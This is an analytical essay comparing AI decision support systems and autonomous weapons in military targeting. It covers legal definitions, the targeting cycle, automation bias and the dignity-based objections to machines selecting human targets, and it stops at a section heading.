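# Decision support systems and autonomous weapons in targeting: human choice and dignity

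## How targets are chosen and where machines enter

Armed forces use software at many points in choosing whom and what to attack. A decision support system analyses data and recommends targets or attacks, which a person must approve before anyone uses force. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Diplomats have argued about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly over whether attacks by such weapons could comply with the laws of war and who would be responsible for mistakes. Some critics also argue that a weapon offends human dignity if it selects and kills a person without a human decision about that person in particular, even if the killing is lawful. Decision support systems have drawn less diplomatic attention, and a common reason for treating them more leniently is that a person still decides whether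 to attack.

An enemy soldier is carrying water back to a trench. In one army, software compares drone video with intercepted phone signals, marks him as a probable fighter and shows him on an officer's screen. The officer approves the strike, and a crew fires a missile. In another army, a drone that took off an hour earlier is circling the same field. Its software matches the man's outline and rifle to a stored description of an enemy soldier, and the drone fires. The law permits both attacks, and the missile may be the same, but the officer in the first army could have left him alone. The ability of a person not to attack a target that the law permits attacking is called the option to refrain. It is an open question whether people who work from machine recommendations really have that option, and whether having it answers the objection from dignity.

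### The targeting cycle

Military doctrine treats targeting as a cycle, because the results of one attack are used to plan the next. A comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), condenses several published doctrines into four phases. Commanders set goals, staff identify targets and choose the means of attack, forces carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. In practice, the phases overlap and sometimes run in reverse order.

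The process of targeting one soldier can be divided more finely into seven steps. Sensors, informants or intercepted messages first show that somebody is there (finding), and analysts work out that he is a soldier and not a farmer (identifying). Someone then proposes him as a target (nominating). A lawyer or trained officer checks whether the law allows the attack and estimates the harm to civilians (legal review), and an authorized commander accepts, rejects or postpones the proposal (approval). A crew finds the man again, confirms that he is the right one and strikes (attack). Afterwards, analysts look at what the strike hit (assessment).

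The order of steps in targeting differs between armed forces. *Target Selection by Machines* (Aurel Sari, Lieber Institute, 2026) describes NATO's version, in which political guidance first determines which sets of targets planners may consider, and staff decide whether a target is lawful before they nominate it. For targets that appear without warning, NATO forces apply the same criteria in a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Each stage narrows the list of candidates. A soldier fetching water, for example, could be dropped at any stage for reasons unrelated to law, such as a shortage of missiles or a commander's reluctance to kill him.

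The two kinds of system enter this process at different places.

| Step | Decision support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Filters and flags data from many sources | Searches its assigned area after launch |
| Identifying | Compares data on a person or object with patterns from known targets | Compares sensor readings with a stored target profile |
| Nominating | Proposes and ranks targets | Makes no proposal to anyone |
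| Legal review | Can estimate civilian harm for the reviewer | People review the type of target, the area and the duration before launch |
| Approval | A person accepts or rejects the particular target | A person approves the launch without knowing the particular target |
| Attack | Can track the target while people order the strike | Selects the particular target and strikes it |
| Assessment | Can estimate the damage | Needs no part in it |

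Blanchard and Bruun place autonomous weapons only in the third phase, the execution of the mission. They say decision support systems can be used in all four phases, though they regard using them to set overall goals as more an aspiration than a practice. An autonomous weapon carries out the strike itself. It applies a general decision that people made in advance, for instance that armed men in this field are targets, and identifies the particular man to strike. With a decision support system, the user makes that particular decision. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a farmer for a soldier, the strike follows unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system kills the farmer only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

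The systems also meet different military needs. Analysts cannot review all the video and signals that modern sensors collect, and decision support reduces the amount they have to go through. Autonomous weapons offer speed, persistence and reach, including in places where the enemy jams radio links and a drone cannot receive approval from its base.

### Definitions, and what they leave out

The United States Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. The Directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, points out in a 2026 working paper that the Directive defines an operator as a person, so approval by another computer would not count as intervention by an operator.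 The definition also includes supervised systems, which attack without an operator's approval unless a person stops them in time.

In its May 2021 position, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, similarly described autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. It said that after launch, sensor readings that match a general target profile trigger the strike, so the user does not choose or know the specific target, or know exactly when or where the strike will occur. A weapon can fit this description without using artificial intelligence. Blanchard and Bruun note that some writers class landmines as autonomous weapons.

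The most recent definition comes from the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

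The word "engaging" leaves decision support outside this wording, because software that only recommends a target doesn't attack anything. The phrase about intervention also leaves it outside, since an officer's approval is an intervention. SIPRI had already concluded that an earlier draft would not cover AI-enabled decision support. The verbs "identifying" and "selecting" do less to exclude it. A program that picks the water carrier out of ten thousand people and ranks him first has identified him and done much of the selecting. Sari's post for the Lieber Institute nevertheless uses selection to distinguish the two kinds of system, arguing that decision support only informs a choice that people make. That is right if approving a nomination amounts to choosing the target. If the officer approves whatever comes up, the machine has in effect selected the target, and the system falls outside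 the definition only because the officer clicked to approve.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair of the group recorded some understandings, which appear in a United Nations transcript. Under these understandings, whether a system meets the definition depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its primary function. A system still meets the definition when people give it a category of targets and it determines which members of the category to attack. The case is different when the people planning the attack have themselves determined a specific group to attack, such as a particular enemy formation.

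Even so, the boundary is less firm than it looks. The group's earlier draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required a "functionally integrated" combination of weapon and components. Sari, in the EJIL: Talk! post, argues that "operating together" is looser. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the same program may send its output to an analyst at one time and straight to a weapon at another. Read literally, paragraph 25 might cover a component merely because it could contribute to an autonomous attack. Blanchard and Bruun give the related example of the American Patriot air defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target the system has detected and selected; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages without the operator. They conclude that a system's character can depend on its configuration and rules of engagement as much as on the machine itself.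 If classification depends on capability, a Patriot battery would seem to count as autonomous even in manual mode. The mode in use matters more for the moral question, because in manual mode the operator can decline to fire.

The adopted report does not address dignity. The 2025 draft called for "due regard for ethical considerations", but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version dropped this reference and covers only the laws of war. States have since agreed only to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

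### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and engineers often describe these arrangements by a person's place in a "loop", the sequence from detecting a target to attacking it. A person is in the loop when the system cannot attack until that person approves, as with decision support or a Patriot in manual mode. A person is on the loop when the system will attack by itself but the person is watching and can stop it, as with a supervised system. A person is out of the loop when the system attacks and nobody is in a position to intervene.

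The terms are useful, but they describe only a person's position relative to the loop. An officer who has two hours and a full intelligence file is in the loop, as is one who has ten seconds and a coloured box on a video feed. A supervisor on the loop with a clear view and a minute to abort may have a better chance of sparing someone than the second officer. The terms also give little indication of which decision the person makes. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon has made a serious decision, but may be out of the loop when the weapon selects a particular person to attack. For reasons like these, many states and campaigners prefer to speak of meaningful human control, a contested standard that requires people to keep sufficient control over the use of force, though they disagree about how much is sufficient.

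### What the officer sees

A decision support system for targeting typically gives its user a short record containing a name or reference number, a score, a map position, an image or video clip, and sometimes a suggested weapon. Israel's Lavender and the American Maven, the best-known of these systems, show different information. Some systems only flag information or forecast the enemy's movements. Others propose that a person or object be treated as a target, and such a proposal is called a nomination.

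The score usually comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal settings to fit past examples so that it can sort new ones. Engineers supply data on people whom intelligence officers already regard as fighters, such as whom they call, where they sleep and how they move around. The program then calculates how closely other people resemble them. Blanchard and Bruun describe target lists built this way, from correlations between one individual's pattern of life and those of other suspects. Someone also has to set the score above which a person goes on the list. A man can therefore score highly because he resembles suspected fighters, even if nobody has seen him do anything hostile.

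Such a score differs from the probability that the man is a fighter, though the two are easily confused. In an invented example, a territory has a million adults, 20,000 of them fighters, and a program flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 18,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians, so more than a third of the people on the list are civilians. Wherever fighters are a small part of the population under surveillance, civilians can make up a large share of the list even if the program wrongly flags very few of them.

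Other parts of the record come from different sources. Image-recognition software trained on labelled pictures draws a box around a shape and attaches a label with a confidence figure. The position may come from a phone or from the drone's coordinates. A program can suggest a weapon by comparing the munitions within range with the size of the target and the buildings around it. Language models have begun to appear here too. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and the laws of war. Older systems apply rules written by engineers instead of learning from data.

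Decision support software can help an officer decide whether to hold fire. It can map hospitals and water mains around a target to show what a strike might destroy, and an officer who no longer has to read raw intercepts has more time to think. But the software also determines which people and facts the officer sees first, or sees at all. Even engineers often cannot tell why a program produced a given score, and the program may fail without visible signs in surroundings unlike those it was trained on. These conditions increase the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

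### What the law allows

International humanitarian law governs how parties fight a war, and its rules on targeting include distinction, proportionality and precautions. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible.

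Members of a state's armed forces, apart from medical and religious personnel, are lawful targets because of their status, even when they are asleep, retreating or carrying water. It is unlawful to attack soldiers who have surrendered, been captured or are too wounded or sick to fight. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, and lawyers disagree about how this rule applies to members of non-state armed groups. Objects are lawful targets if they contribute effectively to military action and their destruction offers a definite advantage. Some objects, such as tanks, qualify by their nature, while others qualify only because of how they are used. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries troops and then returns to carrying civilians.

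Proportionality weighs harm to civilians and civilian objects, but not the soldier's own death. If he is alone in his field and shows no sign of surrender, the law on its prevailing reading permits the attack but does not require it. His survival may therefore depend entirely on someone choosing not to fire.

The duty to verify targets shows why lawyers dispute whether autonomous weapons can satisfy these rules. Sari, writing for the Lieber Institute, divides the duty into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the particular person or object is the one classified. The last task is separate because knowing that rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. When people choose the target beforehand, they can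 finish all four tasks before launch. With the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area in search of enemy radars, the weapon does some of this work after launch. People decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signals and set how closely a signal must match. The weapon then finds an emitter, checks the match and dives on it, or breaks off if the signal stops.

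According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that the user must be satisfied at that moment that every possible strike will be lawful. Sari replies that there is no particular target to verify at activation, so the machine has to do part of the legal work, and that the law allows this. Both accept that no person examines the particular target between the weapon's choice and its strike.

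The difficulty is greatest with human targets. A soldier can raise his hands or fall wounded within a second, after which attacking him is unlawful. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of violations, and it wants them banned.

The comparison from here on assumes, for argument's sake, that both kinds of system could obey the law. This assumption is generous, especially to the autonomous weapon, but it separates complaints about error from complaints about dignity, which people easily confuse. If a drone shot surrendering men, the complaint would be about its errors. The same complaint would apply to badly trained infantry, and better engineering might one day remove it. The dignity objection is supposed to hold even when no person or machine has made a mistake. If both attacks on the water carrier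 are lawful and strike the right man, accuracy and legality cannot explain why one would wrong him more than the other, so the difference to examine is the human decision about him.

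## The dignity objections to autonomous weapons

Critics who believe that the autonomous drone wrongs the water carrier, and that the officer's missile does not, usually appeal to dignity to explain the difference. Writers on autonomous weapons mostly use the word to mean a worth that all human beings have because they are human and that nobody can take from them, rather than its everyday senses of composure or high rank, which a person can lose. Zając (2020) points out in *No Right To Mercy* that the German word *Menschenwürde* carries this sense of inherent worth more clearly. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, calls dignity a status, a high moral standing that limits what others may do to the person who has it. Much of the idea comes from Immanuel Kant, who held that nobody may treat a human being merely as a means. The limit that matters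 most here forbids treating a person as a mere thing that others may use or clear away.

A person can have this status and still be a lawful target. The leading critics are not pacifists, so they have to show that the manner of killing can be wrong even when the killing itself is not. The laws of war already make this distinction by forbidding armies to kill enemy soldiers by treachery or with weapons that cause needless suffering. The critics want to add a ban on letting machines select whom to kill.

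The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that the word "dignity" adds much. In a 2016 chapter, Birnbacher complains that writers inflate the term by applying it to humanity as a whole when it belongs to individuals, stretching it to cover everything immoral, or using it to express disgust and end the conversation. Birnbacher ties dignity to a short list of basic rights, including a right against severe humiliation and a right not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends. *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (Sharkey, 2019) discusses the chapter at length, as does Zając. Zając draws a strict test from Birnbacher's account, under which it makes no sense to say that someone's dignity suffered but none of their rights did.

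Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, answer the charge that dignity is vague by pointing out that "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, and the laws of war depend on both. Birnbacher raises a stronger objection by asking critics of autonomous weapons to name the wrong and the person who suffers it. But Zając's test cannot settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree precisely about whether people have a right to a human decision before they are killed.

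Scholars also disagree about whose dignity is at stake. Birnbacher considers civilians the only serious candidates, because soldiers know what war involves and can sometimes opt out. Zając, who otherwise builds on Birnbacher's work, rejects this, arguing that the ban on treachery would make no sense if the manner of killing could never wrong a soldier. Birnbacher accepts that weapons can offend the dignity of bystanders by terrifying those who live beneath them, but Sharkey notes that remotely piloted drones may do the same.

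Autonomous weapons may also harm the dignity of the side that uses them. Christof Heyns, the South African human rights lawyer who brought autonomous weapons before the UN Human Rights Council in 2013, argues in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017) that people lose the chance to act as moral agents when a machine kills in their name. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, argues that the harm falls on the living rather than the dead, because war at machine speed leaves people too few occasions to reflect and judge for themselves. If Saxon is right, the person killed has no dignity complaint, and the wrong is done to the officer the weapon replaced. Most defenders of the dignity objections believe the person killed is wronged too.

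### A machine cannot value life

Heyns argues that whoever decides to kill a human being must be able to understand what a life is worth. He considers using an autonomous weapon wrong even when it strikes the right person, because no human decides to kill that particular person and a machine cannot understand that worth. He admits that some people don't value life either, but holds that a machine by its nature never could.

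The behaviour of real soldiers poses a problem for this argument. Heller (2023), an international lawyer, says that decades of psychological research contradict the critics' picture of a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger in combat. Zając adds that very few soldiers, even among those who fought well in a just cause, can have had the full value of an enemy's life in mind when they fired, and nobody could check whether they did.

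Zając also discusses a case from the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who think it would be wrong to send a known sociopath into combat even if he followed every rule. Zając suspects that we object only because we doubt the sociopath would keep following the rules. If we were certain he would, we might tell him to feel differently about his work, but we would hardly tell him to stop defending his country.

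Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, defend the critics. They say that nobody in the debate assumes soldiers are good, or even mostly good. They argue that even a flawed human being has their own experiences to draw on and some idea of what a violent death is, and that a machine has neither. The objection is therefore about what the decision-maker is capable of, regardless of what a soldier is thinking at the time.

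Heller also argues, as Schwarz and Renic also report, that the objection mistakes a tool for a person. Human beings program the weapon and determine which kinds of people it will attack, and they can understand the value of life. Schwarz and Renic reply that critics object because the machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement, and that they need not think it decides as people do. That seems right, but it changes the objection. Nobody objects to bullets because they don't understand the value of life. The complaint is now that no person with the right understanding decides at the right moment, and the critic needs a separate argument for human deliberation to show why someone must.

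### The target becomes a thing

The German political scientists Rosert and Sauer argue that an autonomous weapon reduces its victim to "a data point in an automated killing machinery". Heyns similarly says that the target becomes an object for destruction. The argument has two premises: dignity forbids treating a person as a thing, and a weapon that attacks whatever matches its stored profile treats people as things.

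Kahn gives the example of a university that wants to clear a derelict building of vermin carrying a lethal disease, and can send in either workers or an autonomous robot. Few people would object to using the robot, but many would object if an army sent such a robot against human beings, even if it picked its targets as accurately as a soldier would. On this view, using the machine expresses contempt for the people it kills.

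Zając disputes the second premise. Soldiers attack enemies because they pose a threat, and treating someone as a threat is different from treating him as a mere thing. A weapon that obeyed the laws of war would stop when the water carrier raised his hands, so it would not treat him as an exterminator treats a rat. The choice of weapon also probably does not express contempt in every case. An army might send an autonomous drone because the enemy is jamming its radio links, or because it expects the drone to harm fewer civilians, and neither reason implies contempt for the man being targeted.

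Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, accepts that autonomous weapons offend dignity and supports banning them, but finds that the objection does not apply only to them. If treating people as expendable violates their dignity, all war may do so, and if causing extreme suffering and humiliation violates it, chemical and nuclear weapons do too. The objection singles out autonomous weapons only if a killer must be able to value the life it takes, which brings the argument back to Heyns's first objection. Sharkey therefore thinks that campaigners should not rely on dignity alone, and puts more weight on the inability of machines to tell civilians from combatants. Rosert and Sauer draw the opposite conclusion about strategy. They argue that better technology might one day enable machines to make this distinction, and that a case built on their inability to do so would then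 fail, while the offence to dignity would remain.

Some people reply that it makes no difference to the dead what killed them. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) adds that such violations would often be invisible in practice. The water carrier may never learn whether a person chose him. But people can be wronged without ever finding out, as when a friend betrays a confidence. Rosert and Sauer also stress the effect on the society that does the killing, which might lose touch with humanitarian norms if no soldier had to bear the killing on their conscience.

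Kahn grants, for the sake of argument, that using the machine expresses contempt for enemy soldiers. Suppose that an officer in a just war must take a position with either undisciplined troops, who will probably attack civilians, or a machine that reliably spares them. Kahn regards contempt for enemy soldiers as a lesser violation of dignity than failing to protect civilians, and concludes that dignity itself would require the officer to use the machine. Someone who thinks that treating people as things is always forbidden will reject this ranking, but must then explain why the soldiers' claim to dignity takes priority over the civilians'.

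### Killing requires human deliberation

Peter Asaro, a philosopher and leading campaigner against autonomous weapons, bases the objection on the nature of law. In Sharkey's account of his argument, the rules of war, unlike the rules of chess, require interpretation. For instance, to decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, someone must judge what that civilian is doing and why. Asaro infers that the law presupposes human combatants, who may not hand over the power to start a lethal attack to an unsupervised machine. He proposes an explicit rule that taking a human life requires an informed and considered human judgement.

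Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, reach a similar conclusion from administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. They see modern warfare as states exercising executive power against individuals. Officials who hold such power have a duty to exercise discretion. This ordinarily means considering the case in front of them and not just applying a policy fixed beforehand, which is all an autonomous weapon can do.

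Heyns compares killing by autonomous weapons to a mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think that a legislature violates the right to life if it orders judges to execute everyone who meets certain criteria, because no one then considers whether this defendant should die. Heyns also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the defence minister to have a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because doing so would have violated the dignity of the people on board. In Heyns's view, programming an autonomous weapon has the same fault as that law, because it settles in advance and in the abstract that a certain category of people may die.

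The analogy with the death penalty is weaker than it looks. A judge sentences a prisoner who is already in custody, for something the prisoner did, whereas soldiers may attack an enemy because of his status alone, as Heyns acknowledges. Asaro says that people deserve a valid reason for the loss of their lives. Saxon similarly objects that the laws of war have never obliged combatants to give their victims one.

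Heller's example is reconnaissance by fire, in which soldiers shoot into a place where the enemy may be hiding, not knowing who, if anyone, is there. If this is acceptable, a justified killing can't require deliberation about each victim. Schwarz and Renic reply that even a soldier who does not know whom the bullets will hit understands what it means to kill and can take responsibility for it. Heyns similarly concedes that deliberation need not precede every release of force, as long as someone deliberates at some point in the process that leads to an attack. This makes the objection more plausible but also easier to meet, since the person who launched the drone over the water carrier's field may have deliberated carefully about whether to attack the soldiers there.

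Zając thinks the whole argument confuses process with result. If a machine reliably reached the decisions that human experts in the law would recommend, its decisions would not be arbitrary, and if it did not, the complaint would be that it broke the law. This is a strong reply to Asaro's claim that machines cannot interpret legal rules. It is weaker against Lieblich and Benvenisti, because courts in many countries can set aside an official's decision when the official never considered the case, even if the outcome was defensible.

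### A machine cannot show mercy

Heyns's remaining objection concerns people whom the law does not protect from attack. A soldier under attack can hope that the enemy will take pity on him, however slim the chance, and an autonomous weapon removes that hope. Heyns describes two barriers that have traditionally protected soldiers from being killed. The attack must be legal, and a human being must also think it warranted in this case. Autonomous weapons remove the second barrier, the kind of human judgment that the German pilot Franz Stigler exercised in December 1943 when he escorted a badly damaged American bomber to safety, though he could lawfully have shot it down.

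Of the dignity arguments Zając reviews, he finds only the one about mercy both valid and distinct; the others fail or reduce to arguments about legal compliance or consequences. But he considers it far too weak to justify a ban, because the harm that results from sparing enemy soldiers usually falls on other people. When the Confederate army was fleeing Richmond near the end of the American Civil War, the Union general Ulysses Grant chose not to fire artillery at the men crowded on a bridge, partly because he expected to capture them soon. His own troops had to fight some of them again the following week. Ordinary soldiers know less than Grant did about what will happen to the enemies they spare. Zając argues that if soldiers' cause is just, their acts of mercy probably do more harm than good on average.

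Zając makes an exception for people forced to fight, above all children. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier, has described how his unit saw a six-year-old acting as a spotter for the Taliban and refused even to consider killing the child. Zając thinks armies could program weapons to hold fire in such cases, and that a machine, which has no life to protect, could take greater risks to capture people alive. Lim (2019) questions the objection on different grounds, arguing that the capacity for emotion cannot be a morally relevant difference between humans and autonomous weapons.

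The estimate that mercy does more harm than good depends heavily on whether the cause is just. Zając says that soldiers whose war is unjust should not be fighting at all. But they do fight, and their mercy spares people they have no right to kill. Since both sides in a war can buy autonomous weapons, the estimate should also count the value of mercy on the unjust side. A programmed rule to spare children would save many of the same lives, but only in situations that someone had foreseen.

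It is harder to say how much mercy should count against other lives. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, finds it ethically problematic to reject these weapons even if they would cause fewer civilian casualties and less needless suffering among combatants. Heyns answers this kind of argument by pointing out that human rights law forbids torture even when torture would save lives. The comparison works only if being selected for death by a machine is a similarly grave wrong, and losing a slim hope of mercy is not obviously one. That loss could still be a reason to restrict the weapons where the gain in civilian lives is small or doubtful.

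People may spare an enemy for reasons other than pity. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base a fifth objection, the choice argument, on the broader human freedom to refrain from force even when the law permits it.

### A landmine, a barrage and a sniper

The four objections also apply to older weapons such as the anti-personnel landmine, which kills whoever steps on it. A landmine can't value life or show mercy, nobody deliberates about the victim, and it reduces a person to a weight on the ground. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, reports that several critics of autonomous weapons compare them to mousetraps, and the comparison suits a landmine even better. Yet according to Rosert and Sauer, the campaign that led to the 1997 ban on these mines stressed that they could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. If the dignity objections are sound, laying a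 mine would have been wrong even where only soldiers could step on it.

A critic can accept that conclusion, but it is harder to accept for the CAPTOR, an American sea mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Heller cites it as a precedent, while Schwarz and Renic consider it too simple to compare with weapons that use AI to identify targets across a much wider range. The people who lay such a mine do have a better idea of what it will hit, but the submarine's crew still die without any human decision about them in particular.

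In an artillery barrage, the gunners fire at map coordinates and may never see the people they kill. They can understand the value of life, and their commander can deliberate about the bombardment, but nobody considers the individual soldiers being shelled, who have no way to appeal for mercy. If dignity requires attention to each person, barrages violate it, and so does much of modern warfare. If dignity requires only deliberation about the attack as a whole, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against a known group of soldiers in a small area may also meet that requirement.

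The critic's best reply is that the artillery commander acts on what is known about the trench now, whereas someone who launches a drone for a long patrol is guessing about whom it will meet. Heyns accepts such a distinction, and suggests that people might keep meaningful control over a weapon that enters a building to attack one commander they have already identified, provided it strikes soon after launch. The offence to dignity is then a matter of degree, and depends on how much the people who launch the weapon know and how long it searches.

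A sniper sees the target's face, has time to think and can lower the rifle, and so seems to meet every demand. Yet the same sniper may feel nothing, regard the man in the scope as a shape, and fire because of orders. If that killing respects dignity, it is enough that the sniper *could* have valued the man's life and shown him mercy. If it does not, people routinely violate dignity in war, and leaving the decision to them does not guarantee that they will respect it.

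### What each objection requires of a human being

Each objection can therefore be read leniently, as requiring only that a person be able to do something, or strictly, as requiring that they actually do it.

| Objection | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| A machine cannot value life | The person who decides can understand what it means to kill this human being | That person has this in mind when deciding |
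| The target becomes a thing | Someone is in a position to see the target as a human being, and not only as a match with a profile | Someone does see him that way |
| Killing requires deliberation | Someone has the authority, information and time to judge whether this attack is warranted | Someone makes that judgement and takes responsibility for it |
| A machine cannot show mercy | Someone can learn enough about the target to feel pity, and can then spare him | Someone seriously considers sparing him |

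The deliberation objection makes little sense on the lenient reading, because an official who could have considered a case but did not has not deliberated. The mercy objection requires only the lenient reading, because Heyns asks that the target have some hope of mercy, however small.

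## The argument from the freedom not to fire

In *Looking back on the Spanish war* (1943), George Orwell describes an enemy soldier who jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet in full view, presumably with a message for an officer. The man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not fire. By his own account he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held back partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at Fascists, but "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a ...".

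The runner was a lawful target. The American philosopher Michael Walzer collects similar cases in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), an influential book on the ethics of war. In each case, a soldier has an enemy in his sights but lets him live because the enemy is doing something like bathing or smoking a cigarette. Walzer agrees that the rules of war allow such killings. But in a passage that *Programmed to Obey* quotes, he says that the refusals seem to go to the heart of those rules, because recognizing someone's right to life means recognizing a fellow creature whose person is as valuable as one's own.

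Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, retells another of Walzer's cases with less sympathy for the men who held their fire. At Anzio in Italy during the Second World War, British soldiers spotted a German who was too busy enjoying the spring day to notice that they could shoot him. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to scare him away. Their sergeant told them they should have shot him, since he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were. The choice argument is meant to explain why the freedom to make such decisions matters even if the sergeant was right about this one.

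### From pity to choice

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus based an argument against autonomous weapons on refusals of this kind in *What's so bad about killer robots?* (2016). He agrees with defenders of the weapons that they only execute targeting decisions that human programmers have made, but he objects to how they execute them. A soldier who has taken aim can still decide not to fire, perhaps out of pity, whereas an autonomous weapon that has picked out a person will carry out its programming. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus describes this as losing any chance to revise a decision to kill. He thinks that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, so it is good that someone can still decide against it. He does not claim that enemy soldiers have a right to be spared, and he does not rely on dignity.

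Heyns uses the phrase "It's lawful, but it's awful" for cases in which a person holds back from a killing the law permits. He fears that the arms market may lead manufacturers to set autonomous weapons to use all the force the law allows. If they did, the weapons would kill people whom soldiers would have spared.

Shany and Shereshevsky take up both ideas but do not require a good motive. In a summary of their article, they say that a soldier may hold back out of compassion, a wish to make reconciliation easier after the war, confusion or whim. They value the soldier's freedom to choose, so they need not prove that soldiers' kinder feelings outweigh their anger and fear. Their argument also differs from arguments about competence. Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that people should make the lethal decisions in close combat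 because machines cannot judge such confused scenes. Shany and Shereshevsky assume a machine that follows the law at least as well as any soldier, and they still object to it.

They make two arguments, one from the structure of the laws of war and one from human agency. The arguments have different premises, so an objection that weakens one may not affect the other.

### A permission that becomes an instruction

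The first argument starts from the fact that the law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them. Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as a ceiling on the harm that armies may do, and the harm that armies actually do as a floor below it. They regard the gap between the two as an essential part of how the law makes war more humane. If an army programmed a machine to attack every lawful target it found, the floor would rise to the ceiling, and the legal permission to attack would in effect become an instruction.

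Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 enemy soldiers come within range of a battalion over a month, and all of them are lawful targets throughout. Human crews attack 92. They spare two who are bathing, one who looks about fifteen, three who are burying a friend, and two more for reasons nobody can give afterwards. An autonomous weapon, set to attack every lawful target and never mistaken about the law, attacks all 100. A lawyer who examined the strikes one at a time, which is how Heyns says compliance must be judged, would find no fault with either force, and the eight extra deaths would show up only in the total. Shany and Shereshevsky fear a larger version of this, something close to total war in which every attack is lawful.

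Nobody knows how large the gap is in real wars. Heller doubts that it is worth protecting, and says that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to. But the figure behind this claim, from the Vietnam War, is the share of soldiers who shot at the enemy, not the share who killed. What soldiers do in a firefight is also poor evidence of what they do when they catch an enemy bathing. If one soldier in ten did hold fire, the gap would be wider than in the invented example.

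Restraint is only one cause of the gap. People also fail to attack because they are afraid or short of ammunition. If the battalion had only 92 missiles, the machine would leave eight men alive too. The argument from the structure of the law is therefore strongest where weapons are cheap and plentiful enough for an army to attack everyone it finds.

### Whose permission it is

The laws of war leave a warring party free not to fire, but it need not give its soldiers that freedom. Armed forces punish disobedience. In the United States, the Uniform Code of Military Justice makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order, and in wartime a court-martial may impose the death penalty for wilfully disobeying a superior officer. A gunner who refuses an order to fire on the water carrier may therefore break his own country's law, although no international rule required the shot. *Programmed to Obey* leaves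 the final choice with the soldier "and others in the chain of command", but does not address the possibility that they disagree.

An order to kill everyone on a hill already turns the permission to kill into an instruction, and armies gave such orders long before they had drones. A party that deploys an autonomous weapon has also chosen to use that permission, since it could have held the weapon back or set it to attack fewer people.

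In practice, armies leave soldiers a good deal of discretion over whether to shoot. Nothing in Orwell's story suggests that anyone had ordered him to shoot that particular man, and a soldier who waits too long or aims wide may never have to explain himself. Leveringhaus goes further and defines human agency, for the purposes of his argument, as refusing to carry out an order. He notes that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even when ordered to.

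But soldiers can disobey because they are people, not because the laws of war give them that power, and their own governments try to train it out of them. The structure of the law supports a freedom not to fire, but a general can exercise that freedom from headquarters. Shany and Shereshevsky therefore need their argument from agency to explain why the last choice has to belong to the person nearest the target.

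### The commander who launches the weapon

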